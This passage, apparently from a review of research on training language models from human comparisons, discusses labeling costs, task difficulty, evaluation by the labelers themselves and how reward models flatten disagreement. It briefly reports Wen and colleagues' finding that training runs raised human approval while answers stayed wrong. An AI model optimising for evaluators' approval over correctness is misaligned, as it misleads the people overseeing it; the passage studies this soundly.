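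Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test a year later, on passages from the openings of books. The same labelers wrote summaries and compared them, and a comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary. The researchers trained 6-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of written summaries and comparisons. The last column below shows the human time each mixture took, where one unit is the time needed for one comparison.

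| Summaries written | Comparisons | Result | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | Baseline | 30,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | About the same as the baseline | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | None | Better than the baseline, with diminishing returns | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Clearly better than 20,000 written summaries | 40,000 |

Replacing half of the written summaries with comparisons saved a third of the human time with both amounts of data. Quality stayed about the same with the smaller amount and improved with the larger one. This is good evidence that comparisons are worth the time they take once a model writes fairly well.

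The test doesn't show that comparisons are the better way to start, because every model in it had first learned from at least 5,000 written summaries. The figures also leave out the computing cost of reinforcement learning, which was high in 2020. The threefold difference in speed is specific to this task. Writing a summary takes much longer than choosing between two, but the difference could be smaller for texts that are very short or hard to check.

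This test also does not settle how well comparisons work relative to a hand-written reward. A fair test would give an engineer the same few hours as the labelers and let the engineer watch the agent and revise the reward, since labelers also see the agent's progress and respond to it.

### Harder tasks with the same method

The early studies needed from 700 to about 65,000 comparisons per task. These counts don't reliably measure task difficulty, because the model, the learning algorithm, the labelers and the type of question all changed along with the task.

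Two of the studies allow a slightly better comparison. In 2017, the same method with the same number of labels, 700, worked well on all eight robot tasks, from balancing a pole to running on several legs. But only the movements became harder across these tasks. The rewards, which the system had to learn from the labels, stayed simple.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the same language model, labelling company and best-of-four question for their style and summarization tasks. They collected 12 times as many labels for summarization. However, they chose these numbers in advance, and their results with fewer labels were too noisy to show how many labels summarization needed.

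A proper test would vary the difficulty of judging in small steps and keep everything else the same. For example, researchers could have labelers compare summaries of texts of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, and measure how many comparisons it takes to train a model to the same quality at each length.

The book study is somewhat encouraging. Labels for the opening part of each book were enough to teach the model to summarize the rest, so longer books didn't need more labels. But this worked because every step was a short summarization task, and quality fell as the steps added up. Few tasks can be divided this way, and Wu and colleagues call it an open question which ones can.

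More labels also can't help if people are usually wrong. Suppose each evaluator has a 41.5% chance of judging an answer correctly, as in the worst case Wen and colleagues measured, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of three would be right only 37% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 4%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the decline would be less regular, but a larger set of labels can still make a reward model more confident in a shared mistake.

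### Grading by the people who trained the model

In the 2017 experiments, benchmark scores provided an independent measure of how well the robots and Atari agents performed. However, each result with human labels came from a single run, a weakness that Metcalf and colleagues later improved on by using ten runs per task.

The text studies had no ground-truth score to check the policy against. Labelers from the same pool supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a policy that learned a preference they all shared would have received a higher grade, even if the preference was a bad one.

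Ziegler and colleagues knew this, and published samples so that readers could judge the results. They also checked the models regularly by labelling results themselves, because they trusted themselves to do it honestly. However, they were uneasy about reporting judgements of their own work, and published only their check of how many summaries were accurate. That check was among the most informative results in the paper, because it showed that the copying policy was good at producing accurate summaries.

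Wu and colleagues improved on this in two ways. Their final graders had read the whole book, so they could catch mistakes that the labelers could not see during training. The researchers also tested whether a separate question-answering model could answer questions about the book from the summaries alone. Its answers beat those of four of six earlier systems, most of them designed for answering questions, on one measure of word overlap with the correct answers. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the summaries, but it does depend on how good the question-answering model is.

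The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows why a measure independent of human approval matters. If they had reported only how often people approved of the answers, all three training runs would have looked like successes. They could see the failure only because they also knew which answers were correct.

The posts summarized in the 2020 experiments were short enough for labelers to check in full, so their approval was reasonable evidence that the summaries were good. As texts get longer and harder to check, a high approval rate becomes weaker evidence that a model has improved.

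### Whose preferences the models learned

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues explicitly defined their task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Given that goal, training labelers to agree with the researchers was a sensible way to get accurate labels, but it means the study can't show what happens when people want different things.

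Of the 21 labelers who answered an optional survey, 62% were women, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. Most had a university degree, and none were over 60. The labelers' backgrounds probably matter little for summaries of Reddit posts, but they could matter much more for a model that answers questions about politics or religion.

The reward model cannot represent a lasting disagreement, because it gives each text one score. Suppose that 60% of labelers choose summary A and 40% choose summary B. Everyone might slightly prefer A and often make mistakes, or 60% might firmly prefer A while 40% firmly prefer B. In both cases, the standard formula scores A higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

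Training then exaggerates this difference. With the 2020 penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by exp(0.41 / 0.05), or roughly 3,300. If both were equally likely at first, the policy would now write A more than 99.9% of the time. Real policies don't fully reach this optimum, but they move towards it. This is the right outcome if the 40% were mistakes, but if they were real preferences, the policy almost never writes B even though two in five people prefer it.

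More careful labelling can help distinguish the two cases. For their research proposals, Baig and colleagues had four researchers judge each set separately, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. At first, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, agreement between the two pairs rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident.

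Some of the original disagreement had simple causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal. The rest reflected real differences over whether a technique would work. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not change a researcher's view of a technique. The 2020 researchers had also found that they agreed much more often after discussing a pair, but discussing all 65,000 comparisons would have been far too slow.

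For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score, which raised agreement to 77%. This makes sense for a test that needs correct answers, but it leaves out many of the pairs on which experts disagree. A model could do well on the test without learning how to handle those pairs.

For more contested tasks, Stiennon and colleagues recommended hiring labelers from the groups that a model affects. This would change whose preferences go into the reward model, but as long as the reward model gives each text a single score, a policy trained against it will still tend to follow the majority of the labelers.
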